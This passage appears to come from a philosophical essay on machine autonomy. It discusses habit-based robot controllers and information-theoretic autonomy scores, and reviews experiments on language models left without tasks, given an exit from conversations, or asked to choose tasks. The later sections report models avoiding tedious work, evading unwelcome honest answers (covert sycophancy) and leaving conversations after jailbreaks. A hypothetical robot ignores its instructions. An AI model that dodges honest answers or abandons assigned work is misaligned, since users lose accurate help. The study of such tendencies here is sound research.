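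The robot has left its assigned task because of something very like a self-generated preference. Nobody offered it the doors and the newspaper stand as options, whereas Iizuka and Di Paolo offered their robot two lights, with a region for each. The circuit came from the robot's own movements. It continues if somebody turns the robot round, but would eventually break down if somebody locked the doors and moved the stand.

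Even so, leaving the route hasn't clearly made the robot more autonomous. Before the builders came, following the route was also a self-sustaining habit. Training had started it, but repetition kept it going, as it did in the robots that Egbert and Barandiaran trained to approach a light. If having a self-sustaining habit makes an agent autonomous, the robot was already autonomous when it was doing its job, and it has since only exchanged one habit for another.

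It may also have become more rigid. Egbert and Barandiaran point out that each habit narrows the range of habits that can form later. A robot that always turns away from the light never reaches the states in which it could acquire a habit of approaching it. The 2022 robots that settled permanently into one pattern are an extreme case. They have commitment without openness, and Di Paolo and Iizuka require both. The robots that changed habits do better, but some of their movement between habits was random, which doesn't count as openness because a robot moving at random isn't responding to its surroundings.

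Compulsions make this worry more serious. A woman who washes her hands forty times a day feels relief each time, which makes her more likely to wash again. If she stopped for long enough, the urge might weaken. Her washing sustains itself and needs certain conditions to persist, yet it would be strange to call her more autonomous because of it, especially when it makes her late for a job she loves.

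Compulsions may not be habits in the psychologist's sense. In *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, patients with the disorder practised sequences of actions for 30 days. The sequences took longer to become automatic in the patients than in healthy volunteers, although the researchers had expected the opposite. But the objection requires only that compulsions keep themselves going, which is the property that was supposed to make habits a source of autonomy.

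Egbert and Barandiaran accept that a habit can harm the organism that has it. They planned to connect the robot's habits to a simulated blood-sugar level, partly to find out how unhealthy habits form and how people with diabetes might reshape them. They leave open whether one habit is enough for autonomy or whether it requires a set of habits that regulate one another.

### Habits that regulate one another

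Barandiaran and Moreno, in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, argue for the second possibility. They describe nervous activity as a web of patterns, each kept stable by other patterns and by the behaviour they produce together. The system is autonomous when its behaviour serves to keep the whole web stable, not just one pattern. They illustrate this with a dog, Coggy, who barks at his owner because the man has come home smelling different. The smell upsets the way Coggy usually recognises his owner, and with it other things he has come to expect, though it doesn't threaten his health.

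They suggest that much of this regulation comes from emotion, which reinforces patterns that fit the web and unsettles the system when something threatens its coherence. They offer this as a hypothesis and say that nobody had studied the brain's overall organisation at the scale needed to test it.

Their account can explain what is wrong with the hand-washing. The habit sustains itself at the expense of the woman's sleep, work and friendships, so it fails by the standard of the web. She would show her autonomy by weakening the habit for the sake of the rest of the web.

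But the web can reorganise itself around the compulsion. She might take a job she can do at home, stop seeing friends who won't wait for her, and plan every journey around places with a sink. Her habits would then support one another again, and giving up the washing would disturb them all. Barandiaran and Moreno could reply that autonomy grows with the number of constraints a system generates for itself, and that her life now contains fewer. That may be true of her, but an elaborate set of rituals can involve more self-imposed constraints than an easy-going life. A web of habits can therefore be complex and self-sustaining but still rigid. To answer the objection, the enactive account has to require that the web also be able to give up even a central habit when circumstances change. That is close to what Di Paolo and Iizuka mean by openness, applied to the whole web.

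*Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) builds some regulation into a simulated robot. Its controller is a network of units, each similar to the 2014 controller. Only one unit steers the robot at a time, and another takes over when the robot's sensor and motor values reach a certain range. The study's example is bouncing a basketball, where pushing the ball down, getting ready for it and receiving it must each leave the hand and the ball in a position from which the next movement can begin.

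The controller strengthens past movements that help to maintain this structure and weakens those that don't. In the 2014 model, by contrast, a pattern that repeats well keeps its strength regardless of its effect on other patterns. The network robot learned a version of Beer's object-discrimination task by trying random movements and repeating the ones that supported its network, without any outside score of its performance.

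However, the investigators had given the robot its network and decided in advance which structure its movements should maintain, so it regulated its behaviour by a standard it hadn't generated. Egbert and Barandiaran's robots have the opposite limitation. Their habits generate their own standards, but nothing in the controller can weaken one habit to protect the others. A direct test of the enactive answer would need a robot that both forms its own network and regulates it. An experimenter could strengthen one habit until it began to crowd out the others, then see whether the robot brought it back under control without anyone having specified which habits to keep.

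## Four small machines scored for autonomy

Calling one robot more autonomous than another is a rough judgement without a scale. Researchers who want a number have mostly used information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon published in 1948. In *Autonomy: An Information Theoretic Perspective*, Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost (2008) proposed what they called a tentative measure. An agent scores highly if knowing its past makes its next state much easier to predict, even for someone who already knows what its environment has been doing.

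### Measuring what the past adds

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has none, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47.

The mutual information between two things is how much learning one reduces your uncertainty about the other, on average. Conditional mutual information is the same average reduction when you already know a third thing. For example, a weather forecast helps you predict whether your neighbour will carry an umbrella, but it helps much less if you can already see the rain.

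Let Sₙ be the state of the system at step n and Eₙ the state of its environment. The score is the conditional mutual information between the system's present and next states, given the environment's history:

score = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

The vertical bar means "given", and m is the number of earlier environmental states the observer takes into account. The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the system's next state when they know only the environment. The second is the uncertainty that remains when they also know the system's present state.

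### Four lamps with a button

Imagine four lamps that can be on or off, each with a button. Every second somebody tosses a coin for each lamp and presses its button if the coin lands heads. The lamps follow different rules:

- **The copier** is on in the second after a press and off otherwise.
- **The coin** ignores the button and goes on or off at random.
- **The clock** ignores the button and alternates between on and off.
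- **The toggle** changes from on to off, or from off to on, whenever somebody presses the button, and otherwise stays as it is. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or.

For simplicity, the observer knows only whether somebody is pressing the button now, so m is 0.

| Lamp | Uncertainty given the button | Uncertainty given the button and the lamp's state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 bits |
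| Coin | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 bits |
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 bit |
| Toggle | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 bit |

The button alone determines what the copier will do, so seeing its lamp adds no information. Neither the button nor the lamp helps predict the coin. The button doesn't help predict the clock either, but if the clock is on, it is about to go off. With the toggle, knowing only that the button is down isn't enough to predict whether the lamp will be on next, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off now. Seeing the lamp removes that uncertainty.

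The clock scores 1 bit only if the observer hasn't been counting seconds from a known start, because otherwise the observer could predict its next state with certainty. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, avoid this dependence on elapsed time by using the long-run share of time a system spends in each state. The clock is on half the time, so it scores 1 bit.

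The measure therefore excludes mere reaction, as in the copier, and mere noise, as in the coin. This is useful because an observer could easily mistake the coin's unpredictability for independence. But the measure gives the same score to a lamp unaffected by its surroundings and to one whose response depends on both its surroundings and its own condition.

### Attempts to separate the clock from the toggle

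Bertschinger and colleagues knew that cases like the toggle were a problem. They say their measure works well when the system can't influence the environment and the two don't interact synergetically. In a synergetic interaction, neither the system nor the environment alone determines what happens next. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) gives exclusive-or as the standard example.

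For a system that fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment's history and using the plain mutual information between the system's successive states. On this second measure, the clock still scores 1 bit, but the toggle drops to 0, because someone who can see the lamp but not the button can't tell whether the lamp is about to change.

Ingel and colleagues distinguish the two lamps using another method, partial information decomposition. It divides the information that the system and the environment provide about the next state into four parts: what only the system provides, what only the environment provides, what either provides alone, and what they provide only in combination. The clock's bit comes entirely from the system, while the toggle's comes entirely from the combination. Ingel and colleagues speculate that the part only the system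 provides may be the better measure of autonomy, but they leave the question open.

Both methods thus favour the clock. Di Paolo and Iizuka would object, since they deny that control from inside is more autonomous than control from outside. However, the toggle is not a good example of autonomy either, because anyone who can see whether it is on can make it do whatever they like. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that autonomy consists of combined information.

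The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed an alternative that is easier to calculate. It comes from Granger causality, an idea from econometrics in which one series of measurements causes another to the extent that it helps predict it. Seth (2010), in *Measuring Autonomy and Emergence via Granger Causality*, applies the idea to a variable's own past. An investigator fits one regression that predicts the variable from the past of external variables, and a second that also includes the variable's own past. Then

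G-autonomy = ln (error variance of the first regression / error variance of the second)

If adding an animal's own past movements to a prediction of its speed reduced the error variance from 4 to 1, its G-autonomy would be ln 4, or about 1.39. Seth tested the measure on a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) later reformulated the measure as part of a method that treats several variables as a group, which suits an agent whose state takes more than one number to describe.

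The regressions are normally linear. Neither the toggle's current state nor its button is correlated with its next state, so a linear regression can't use them to predict it, and the toggle gets a G-autonomy of 0, the same as the coin. The clock's own past predicts it perfectly, so its G-autonomy is infinite, or very large if it occasionally misfires. The choice between the two approaches matters much less for variables that follow a bell curve. Barnett, Barrett and Seth showed in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that Granger causality is then equivalent to transfer entropy, the conditional mutual information between one series' past and another's next state.

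### Records that don't show who is in control

The lamps so far have no effect on their buttons, whereas most agents change their surroundings. Suppose a metronome presses the copier's button every other second, which makes the lamp alternate between on and off. Now suppose an electric eye presses the clock's button one second after the clock's lamp lights up. In this case, the lamp makes the button alternate.

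The two records are identical, with a conditional score of 0 and plain mutual information of 1 bit, although the metronome is in control in one case and the lamp in the other. Finding out which is in control requires intervening, for example by pressing the button out of turn and seeing whether the lamp follows. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version of their measure for systems whose internal workings are known, but say that synergy remains a problem because the effect can't be attributed to either side alone.

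The scores also depend on what we include in the system. Krakauer and colleagues prove that neither score can fall when we move part of the environment into the system. Two toggles in different rooms, each with its own randomly pressed button, score 1 bit each, but 2 bits if we count them as one system. Nobody would call the pair a more autonomous agent than either toggle. Krakauer and colleagues use the scores to look for natural boundaries, enlarging the system until a further addition no longer improves prediction of its future. The pair of toggles shows that a higher score doesn't by itself mean we have found one agent rather than two.

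The self-instructing agent's score, for example, could depend on whether the observer counted the oscillator as part of it. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, say that autonomy is hard to quantify largely because an autonomous system has to constitute itself as a unified whole. They consider integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness. To calculate it, one divides a system in two where the cut does the least damage and measures how much causal power the system loses. The pair of toggles would lose none, because neither lamp affects the other.

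### Evolved machines that did the same job differently

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared these measures and many others on simulated machines small enough to analyse completely. Each had at most four on/off internal units between its sensors and motors. The machines had to follow a path and turn left or right when they reached a symbol.

In the easiest condition, each of two symbols always had the same meaning. In a harder condition, the meanings were random in every trial, so a machine could do well by working out which symbol meant left and remembering it. The hardest condition had four symbols with random meanings. Albantakis ran 50 separate evolutions for each condition and kept one machine from the last generation of each. Of the 150 machines, 97 completed every path: 50 in the easiest condition, 31 in the harder one and 16 in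 the hardest. Some of these had internal units connected in loops, while others passed signals between units in only one direction. She could therefore compare machines that were equally successful but worked differently inside.

The conditional score, which took account of four steps of sensor readings, barely differed between machines in the same condition. It was close to 0 in the easiest condition and about 1 bit in the two harder ones. Albantakis thinks this bit is probably the machine's memory of what the symbols mean. If so, the score depended on what the task required and not on how a particular machine did it.

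It is also debatable whether the bit should count towards autonomy, because the machine acquired it from the environment. A machine that simply stores the last two inputs scores 1 bit if the observer knows only the latest input, and 0 if the observer knows both. Albantakis expects that her machines' bit might also disappear if the score accounted for a longer history, but warns that the measure might then capture only random noise inside the machine. She argues against discounting memory altogether, because memory lets a machine act on more than its immediate surroundings. That seems right, since a person who keeps a promise she made last year is no less autonomous for acting on something that happened to her.

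Other measures did distinguish between machines in the same condition, but they disagreed about which was more autonomous:

| What the measure captures | How Albantakis obtained it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination: how far the system fixes its own next state | Setting sensors and internal units to every possible state, including states that never occurred during the task | Varied considerably within each condition; correlation of 0.70 with the conditional score |
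| Closure: whether the system forms a unified whole | Integrated information of the internal units | Always 0 without loops between units |
| Agency: whether internal units cause the system's actions | Share of internal units in the direct causes of motor outputs | Varied considerably within each condition; no correlation with the other autonomy measures |

One machine from the easiest condition scored low on self-determination and had no integrated information, yet its internal units did much to cause its movements. Another from the same condition had intermediate scores on both measures, but its internal units did little to cause its movements. Which of the two was more autonomous depends on which aspect of autonomy one takes to matter.

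Albantakis concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy, because autonomy depends on how a system produces its behaviour. This is closer to Di Paolo and Iizuka's view than to a functional account based only on what an agent achieves. But her machines do not test precariousness, since their networks stayed fixed during each machine's lifetime and did nothing to maintain themselves.

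### Agents that learned

Ingel and colleagues applied the measures to agents that learn from rewards. In one experiment, an agent with a memory had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols that was sometimes hidden from it. They set the chance of hiding the pattern at values from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and trained 30 agents at each value.

An agent could copy what it saw when the pattern was mostly visible, but had to rely on its memory when the pattern was mostly hidden. In the mostly hidden case, the conditional score made up most of the information that the agent and environment together gave about the agent's next state. But the score in bits fell as the pattern was hidden more often, because the total fell too. Hiding the pattern therefore made these agents more autonomous if autonomy is measured by the score's share of the total, but not if it is measured in bits.

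In the other experiment, food appeared in the corners of a five-by-five grid. An agent got 10 points for reaching it and lost 1 point for every move. Ingel and colleagues defined the agent's state as the corner or corners it was heading for. The agent's autonomy scores fell as training brought it closer to the best possible policy. When the food rarely vanished, the best policy was always to go after it, and the part of the information that belonged exclusively to the agent ended at 0. Ingel and colleagues suggest that the best policies are more restrictive and that suboptimal behaviour leaves more room for autonomy.

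This result depends on the task, so it doesn't establish that an agent gains autonomy by straying from its task. When an agent always chases food, the food determines where it goes, just as the button determines the copier's response. The agent with the hidden pattern, by contrast, relied on its memory to carry out its task, and its state matched the pattern more closely as its success improved.

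Other work applies information theory to language models but measures different things. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates empowerment, which is the information that an agent's actions carry about later states of its environment. An agent could have high empowerment while doing exactly what its user asked. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses language models to estimate how much one speaker's meaning influences what another says next. A similar method might show how much an agent's next message depends on its own earlier messages, given the user's messages, which would be close to the score that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed.

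### Scoring a departure

None of the formulas contains a term for a task. Suppose that on Monday the clock's owner wants it to blink, and on Tuesday the owner decides it should stay dark. The clock keeps blinking. It is now departing from its assigned task, but its score is still 1 bit because nothing about the clock has changed.

A departure can change the score only by changing how much the agent's past shapes its future. Three faults would each stop a lamp from doing what its owner wanted, but they affect the score differently. If the copier starts to behave like the toggle, its score rises from 0 to 1 bit. If the toggle gets stuck off, its score falls from 1 bit to 0, and if it starts blinking like the clock, its score stays at 1 bit.

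A robot with a firm preference may score 0. Suppose an observer records only which light the two-light robot visits, not where the lights are. While the robot goes to light A every time, its next choice is already certain, so knowing its past choices can't reduce the uncertainty, and the score is 0. Over the whole run of 100 pairs, the robot switched four times. If it divided its visits about equally between the lights, knowing its latest choice would reduce the uncertainty about the next from 1 bit to about 0.24, giving a score of about 0.76. The score is higher for the whole run because the robot changed its preference, not because it held either preference more strongly. Iizuka and Di Paolo's restarts are a better measure of commitment.

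One could try to include the task in the formula by counting instructions as part of the environment. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) similarly defines an agent's epistemic autonomy as the degree to which it forms beliefs independently of the people supervising it. Suppose the station's managers tell the cleaning robot each morning, at random, to start in the ticket hall or on the platforms. If the robot always obeys, it scores 0, like the copier. If it chooses where to start at random, it also scores 0. But if it ignores the instruction and starts in the ticket hall for weeks, then on the platforms for weeks, it scores well above 0, because yesterday's choice predicts today's and the instruction doesn't.

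On this version of the measure, a lasting but changeable preference does raise the score of an agent that departs from its instructions. This is probably the best support such measures can give the 2007 conjecture. But a robot with a timer that switched its starting place every month would score just as well. The score doesn't reflect who installed the timer or whether the robot could revise it, and both matter on Boden's account. The measure also underrates the obedient robot, which scores 0 even if it follows the managers' instructions for reasons of its own.

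## Language models allowed to choose what to do or to leave

Companies train language models to predict how text continues, and then to behave as helpful assistants. The models spend nearly all their time answering requests, so observers seldom see what they do when they have several options, and have few choices to score. Two experiments in 2025 gave models more choice than usual. In one, researchers told models they had no task, and in the other, they gave models a way to leave conversations. The models were allowed to make these choices, so they broke no instruction by doing so. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether models have preferences of their own that could cause them to leave an assigned task than of such departures themselves. The figures describe models from 2025 and earlier, which newer ones have since replaced.

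### Ten cycles with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models in a loop. At the start of each cycle, a model received a standing prompt and the note it had written to itself at the end of the previous cycle. It could store, search and delete memories in a database that lasted the whole run. It could also message a human operator, who replied but did not normally start a conversation. It couldn't run code or act on anything outside the experiment. Each model completed three runs of ten cycles, for 18 runs in all.

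Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

| Model | Carried out a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **4** | **7** |

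One of the o3 runs was about algorithms modelled on ants, which mark good routes with scent. Programmers have long used such algorithms, and the agent proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark routes to avoid. It worked out the mathematics, designed a simulation and wrote the program. It couldn't run the program, so it worked through the steps itself and found four bugs.

In a Gemini run, the agent tested whether it could predict its own actions. It forecast that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its stored description of itself. It then decided to predict only the general type of its next action. In an Opus run, the agent began by applying to its own identity the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. After the operator remarked that he was mortal, it finished by reflecting on how an ending can give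 things meaning.

Three of the six models followed the same pattern in all three of their runs. If each run had fallen into a pattern at random, in the overall proportions of 7, 4 and 7, a model's three runs would have matched only about one time in eight. Szeider had set the randomness of the models' output close to zero, which makes repeated runs more alike and their agreement less surprising. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Grok had the lowest possible setting and still produced all three patterns.

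### What the prompt suggested

The prompt allowed each model to do what it wanted, but it also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that had to choose "what to explore". An agent that explored was therefore roughly following the prompt. The o3 agent that studied ants wrote that its objective was to build a knowledge base "through continuous exploration". The prompt also described the models as existing in cycles and writing private notes to themselves, which may have made their own nature an obvious topic.

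The prompt may explain why every run turned into some form of inquiry, but not why the six models differed, since they all received the same one. Szeider reports only one wording. It would be useful to test whether GPT-5 still starts projects when the prompt leaves out the phrase about exploration or describes the agent as designed for rest.

The operator may also have influenced what the agents did. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini sent the operator between five and eight messages per run on average, and none of them ever carried out a project. GPT-5 sent about two and o3 fewer than one, and both did nothing but carry out projects. The more talkative models may have been more inclined to discuss themselves, but the operator's answers also changed the course of some runs. When the Opus agent drew a loose connection to a theorem in logic, the operator challenged it, and the agent turned to scientific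 theories instead.

Later results suggest that the setting strongly affects what models choose to do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models free time in two settings. When the models could only write, their essays were similar, and another model acting as a judge labelled 336 of the 400 "contemplative". When they had a command line and access to the web, their choices varied more. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The comparison with Szeider's results isn't exact, because Opus 4.6 is a later model than the one he tested. Still, his three runs are weak evidence that Opus models prefer philosophy, since philosophy was one of the few things the set-up allowed.

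Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, and he does not claim that the models are self-aware. He also reports that no agent asked for greater abilities or tried to continue after its session ended.

### A way out of the conversation

In Szeider's loop, a model could change the subject but couldn't leave. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, studied what happens when models have an exit. They call taking it "bailing". Part of their motive was concern for the models' welfare: if models turn out to matter morally, an exit would give them some means of withholding consent. They offered it in three ways:

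- a tool that the model could call if it preferred to switch to a new interaction
- a string of capital letters that it could output for the same purpose
- a question, presented as a "well-being check", which the experimenters inserted after each of its replies

Using the exit had no effect on the rest of the conversation, and the standard wording told the model so in each case. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, didn't always understand this. In one conversation it called the exit tool 13 times, concluded that its attempts to leave had failed, and wrote the story the user had asked for.

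Ensign and colleagues estimated how often models would bail in ordinary use by using two large collections of conversations between people and earlier chatbots. Three models with publicly available weights wrote new replies to the users' messages, with the original conversation up to that point as context. The models bailed in 0.28 to 32 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model, the method and the collection.

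These raw figures are probably too high, partly because a different model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. In a separate test, models bailed more often after a reply from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 than after one of their own, enough to inflate the rates by up to four times. Ensign and colleagues don't fully understand why.

The other reason is that some bails were mistakes. When the experimenters asked Qwen2.5-7B, it favoured bailing at 8,319 points in one collection, but it had misunderstood the question in 1,852 of these cases (22 per cent). For example, if a user had been sending sentences to translate, the model might treat the well-being check as the next sentence. After correcting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate that models would bail from 0.06 to 7 per cent of real conversations. The correction may be too strong for some models, since fourfold was the largest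 inflation they found.

They then built a test set called BailBench, based on the situations in which Qwen had bailed and an existing collection of harmful requests. It has 1,630 prompts, ten in each of 163 categories, and 1,460 of them concern harmful requests. In others, the user asks whether they may call the model "bro", or requests a scene about a tuna sandwich forgotten for six months. The median bail rate on this set was 1.7 per cent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 per cent for Anthropic's and 3.9 per cent for models with public weights.

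A model that rarely leaves its task may have no preference, or it may prefer to stay. The same is true of the cleaning robot that keeps to its route.

### Leaving without refusing

Many bails add little to what refusals already show. If a model declines to help with a fraud and then leaves, training it to refuse harmful requests could explain both. A bail is more interesting when the model would have done what the user asked. Ensign and colleagues estimate that such bails occurred in 0 to 13 per cent of the real conversations.

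Part of this range rests on an approximation. A model that calls the tool may output nothing else, so nobody can see whether it would have refused. The experimenters therefore measured refusals in separate trials without an exit and multiplied two probabilities for each prompt:

bails without refusal ≈ P(bail) × P(no refusal)

The formula is correct only if bailing and refusing are independent. If a model bails on a prompt half the time and refuses it half the time, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. But the true figure is 0 if the model bails exactly when it would otherwise have refused, and 50 per cent if it bails exactly when it would otherwise have complied.

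Jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's safety training, give better evidence that refusing and bailing differ. Successful jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate of two Qwen models on BailBench but tended to raise their bail rate. With some jailbreaks, the estimated rate of bails without refusal reached 34 per cent, compared with 0 to 2 per cent normally. The approximation also matters less here, because the product approaches the bail rate as refusals become rarer.

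The experimenters also wrote prompts that made models refuse without bailing. In one, a user asked for help hiding evidence of a bomb in a crowded building. Ensign and colleagues suggest that the model stays because it may be able to talk the user out of it.

### Changes of wording, order and method

If a preference is a choice that withstands disturbance, the obvious way to test a language model's preference is to change the text. Szeider didn't test his patterns this way, so they show consistency only under repetition. Ensign and colleagues made three kinds of change to the text.

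Rewording the offer changed how often models bailed, but they mostly bailed from the same kinds of conversation as before. Some versions let a model "end this chat" or "disconnect from this user" instead of switching to a new interaction.

Changing the order of the options had a larger effect on some models. The small model Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B was offered the exit after 59 harmless prompts chosen to give it no reason to leave. It bailed 59 per cent of the time when the question mentioned bailing first, and 11 per cent when it mentioned continuing first. This model was unusual in bailing from almost everything, but others were also sensitive to order. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the first option on some prompts and the second on others.

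The prompts a model bailed from also varied substantially depending on whether it could leave by calling a tool, writing a string or answering a question. When the experimenters moved the question into the system prompt, they got a pattern that matched none of the other three, and they regard this as unexplained.

Human preferences also change with the wording of a question, as Ensign and colleagues point out, but it matters how much they change. A diner who always takes the first dish on the menu has no preference among the dishes, even if he would never eat shellfish. Similarly, some models seem to have a fairly stable aversion to certain kinds of conversation, especially harmful ones, but an observer can't infer a preference from a single bail. The exit also had no effect, so the results don't show what a model would do if its choice had an effect.

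### Tests in which models must do what they choose

In more recent tests, the model's choice has a consequence. Anthropic includes tests of task preference in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. According to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, the tests for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos, both from 2026, cover only Claude models and only five features of a task: how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it gives the model.

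Wang and colleagues extended the approach to twenty models from ten companies in three experiments. In each trial, a model saw two tasks, named one on the first line of its reply, and then had to do it.

The first offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Some jobs were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The longer version always had twice as many items. A model that always picks the shorter version might only be avoiding long answers, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative jobs that required similar amounts of output:

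aversion to tedium = share of short choices on tedious jobs − share of short choices on creative jobs

A model that picked the short version of 80 per cent of the tedious jobs and 50 per cent of the creative ones would score 0.3. More capable models tended to score higher.

The second experiment offered two questions to answer. Most came from the website Quora, but 20 were "leisure" questions, which Wang and colleagues had worked out backwards from what models wrote when they could write anything. Nearly every model preferred these to questions that people had actually asked. The results are in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players, on which a lead of d points means

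probability of being chosen = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite type of question was usually over 600 points, which corresponds to choosing the favourite about 97 per cent of the time. All twenty models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids displeasing the user by answering a different question.

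The third experiment used tasks from different occupations. Models generally favoured professional and technical work and avoided real estate, though they agreed with one another less about tasks than about questions.

These preferences are clearer than those in the bail study, but the order of the options affected them too. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated its effect separately, so it shouldn't distort the average rankings. However, on the question task, six of the twenty models favoured one position so strongly that they had at least a 76 per cent chance of choosing the option there over an equally attractive one. More capable models appeared to have more consistent preferences, with fewer cases of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For occupational tasks, this trend was no longer statistically significant once Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong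 position biases.

Two other papers give further reasons for caution. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that subtle changes in a prompt can alter which of two short pieces of content a model prefers, and recommends using several prompts. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple formula that predicts two models' choices of task from their internal activity. The formula normally gives harmful tasks lower scores than harmless ones, but the order reverses when a model is playing an evil character. Some information about preferences carries over between characters, so the choices don't depend entirely on the role, but anyone asking what the model prefers may have to specify a character.

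### Preferences without effort

Iizuka and Di Paolo's definition also concerns how strongly an agent carries out its choice. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) studied something close to this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, where they tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they preferred.

The researchers first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 94 per cent. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. The researchers told them that each piece was a competition entry and that the sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. For each task, a model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked highly and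 one for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of other models judged the entries without being told which entry was for which outcome.

Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in other ways, to check that the quality of the work could change and that the judges would notice:

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
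| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance. A model's ranking predicted its other choices very well but didn't affect how well it wrote, while a plain request to try harder clearly did.

This counts against treating every consistent ranking as a preference in the full sense, but it doesn't undermine the results of Wang and colleagues, because their models chose among tasks rather than distant outcomes. A person who strongly prefers gardening to accounting may not write a better essay when somebody promises to fund a garden in return. The result for harmful causes also suggests that outcomes can sometimes affect a model's work, perhaps because of its safety training.

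### Whether untrained-for behaviour is the model's own

Ensign and colleagues say that training doesn't intentionally or directly select for bailing. Wang and colleagues describe many of the preferences they found as emergent, because training objectives don't easily explain them. Companies want models to do tedious work, so presumably none set out to make a model avoid it.

A self-generated preference has to arise from the agent's own activity as well as being unintended, so these examples don't qualify merely because nobody intended them. Trainers can give an agent a preference by accident. Suppose the station cleaning robot's trainers penalise it for driving through spilled drinks, and it learns to avoid anything shiny on the floor, including the polished tiles by the ticket machines. The trainers never wanted this and may not know about it, but the avoidance still comes from their training.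 The robot has done no more to generate it than to generate its avoidance of spilled drinks.

Bailing could easily come from training. Ensign and colleagues suggest that models leave innocent role-play because role-play is associated with jailbreaks. By saying that bailing wasn't selected for, they mean that it may reveal side effects of training for other things. This is a more modest claim than saying that models created the preference themselves.

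An aversion to tedium could come from the text that models first learn from, since people complain about tedious work far more often than they praise it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test which preferences came from this stage, because they had no access to versions of the models from before their training as assistants.

The fact that training produced a preference doesn't show that it can't be the agent's own, since the same reasoning would rule out many human preferences. So knowing whether anyone selected for a behaviour does little to establish whether it reflects the agent's own preference.

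It matters more whether the preference depends on what this particular agent has done. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that an agent's behaviour is authentic, in the sense relevant to autonomy, if it relates back to what the agent has experienced and learned as an individual. The agent doesn't have to be alive or conscious. A cat that has taken to pushing glasses off tables meets this condition, but a single-celled organism doesn't, because it responds to light as others of its kind do, whatever has happened to it.

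By this standard, the consistency in Szeider's study counts against the models' autonomy. Three Opus agents with separate memories all turned to philosophy, which suggests that the tendency was in the model before any of the agents had done anything. In the bail study, too, a model brings the same trained dispositions to every new conversation. These tendencies resemble the single-celled organism's response to light more than the cat's habit.

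An agent's notes are a more promising place to look for autonomy. Partway through its run, the o3 agent came up with the idea of a negative pheromone, which guided what it did in the remaining cycles. The project grew out of the agent's own earlier activity, and a copy with different notes would probably have continued differently.

Szeider has some evidence that such notes can matter a great deal. After the ten cycles, he gave each of the six models the histories of all 18 runs and asked it to rate its own conscious experience from 1 to 10. Grok's average rating was 1 with its own histories and 9.3 with Sonnet's. This shows that a history can shape what an agent does next, but also that an outsider can supply that history. To find out whether an agent had formed a preference through its own notes, one would have to let it develop a project and then try to draw the agent away from it.

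### The case that language models lack a self

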